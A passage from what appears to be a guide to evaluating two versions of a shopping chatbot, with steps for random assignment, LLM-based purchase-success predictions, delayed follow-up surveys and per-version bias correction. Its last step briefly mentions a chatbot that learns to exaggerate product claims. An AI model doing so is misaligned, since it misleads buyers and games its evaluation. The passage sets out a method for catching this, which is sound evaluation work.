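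2. **Assign users to the two versions at random.** At the end of a random share of chats, ask "Was the answer clear?" and "Do you plan to buy this?" Users can answer both on the spot. Explain that a short follow-up may come later, and ask for permission to send it.

3. **Predict success for every session.** Give a language model the product the user chose and the shop's feature table, but not the chatbot's claims about the product. It estimates the probability that the purchase will succeed. Where there is no purchase, it estimates the chance that the user will find something suitable elsewhere. Use the same model and instructions throughout, since an update halfway would change the gap.

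4. **Follow up a random sample from each version.** Invite about 700 users per version and send reminders until about 500 have replied. Ask when the product arrives or after 14 days, whichever comes first, and ask non-buyers too. Start with the facts, such as whether the laptop has a touchscreen and whether the user kept it. Then show the original chat and ask for a hindsight rating.

5. **Correct each version separately.** Add its average gap to its average prediction. With 500 replies per version and a residual spread of 0.4, the difference between the versions has a margin of error of about 5 points. Report the response rates, and compare the predictions for people who replied with those for people who didn't. A clear difference is a warning that the replies may not be representative.

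6. **Repeat the follow-ups after every major update, and keep them out of training.** A correction measured on last month's chatbot may be wrong for a new one, especially if the new one has learned to exaggerate.
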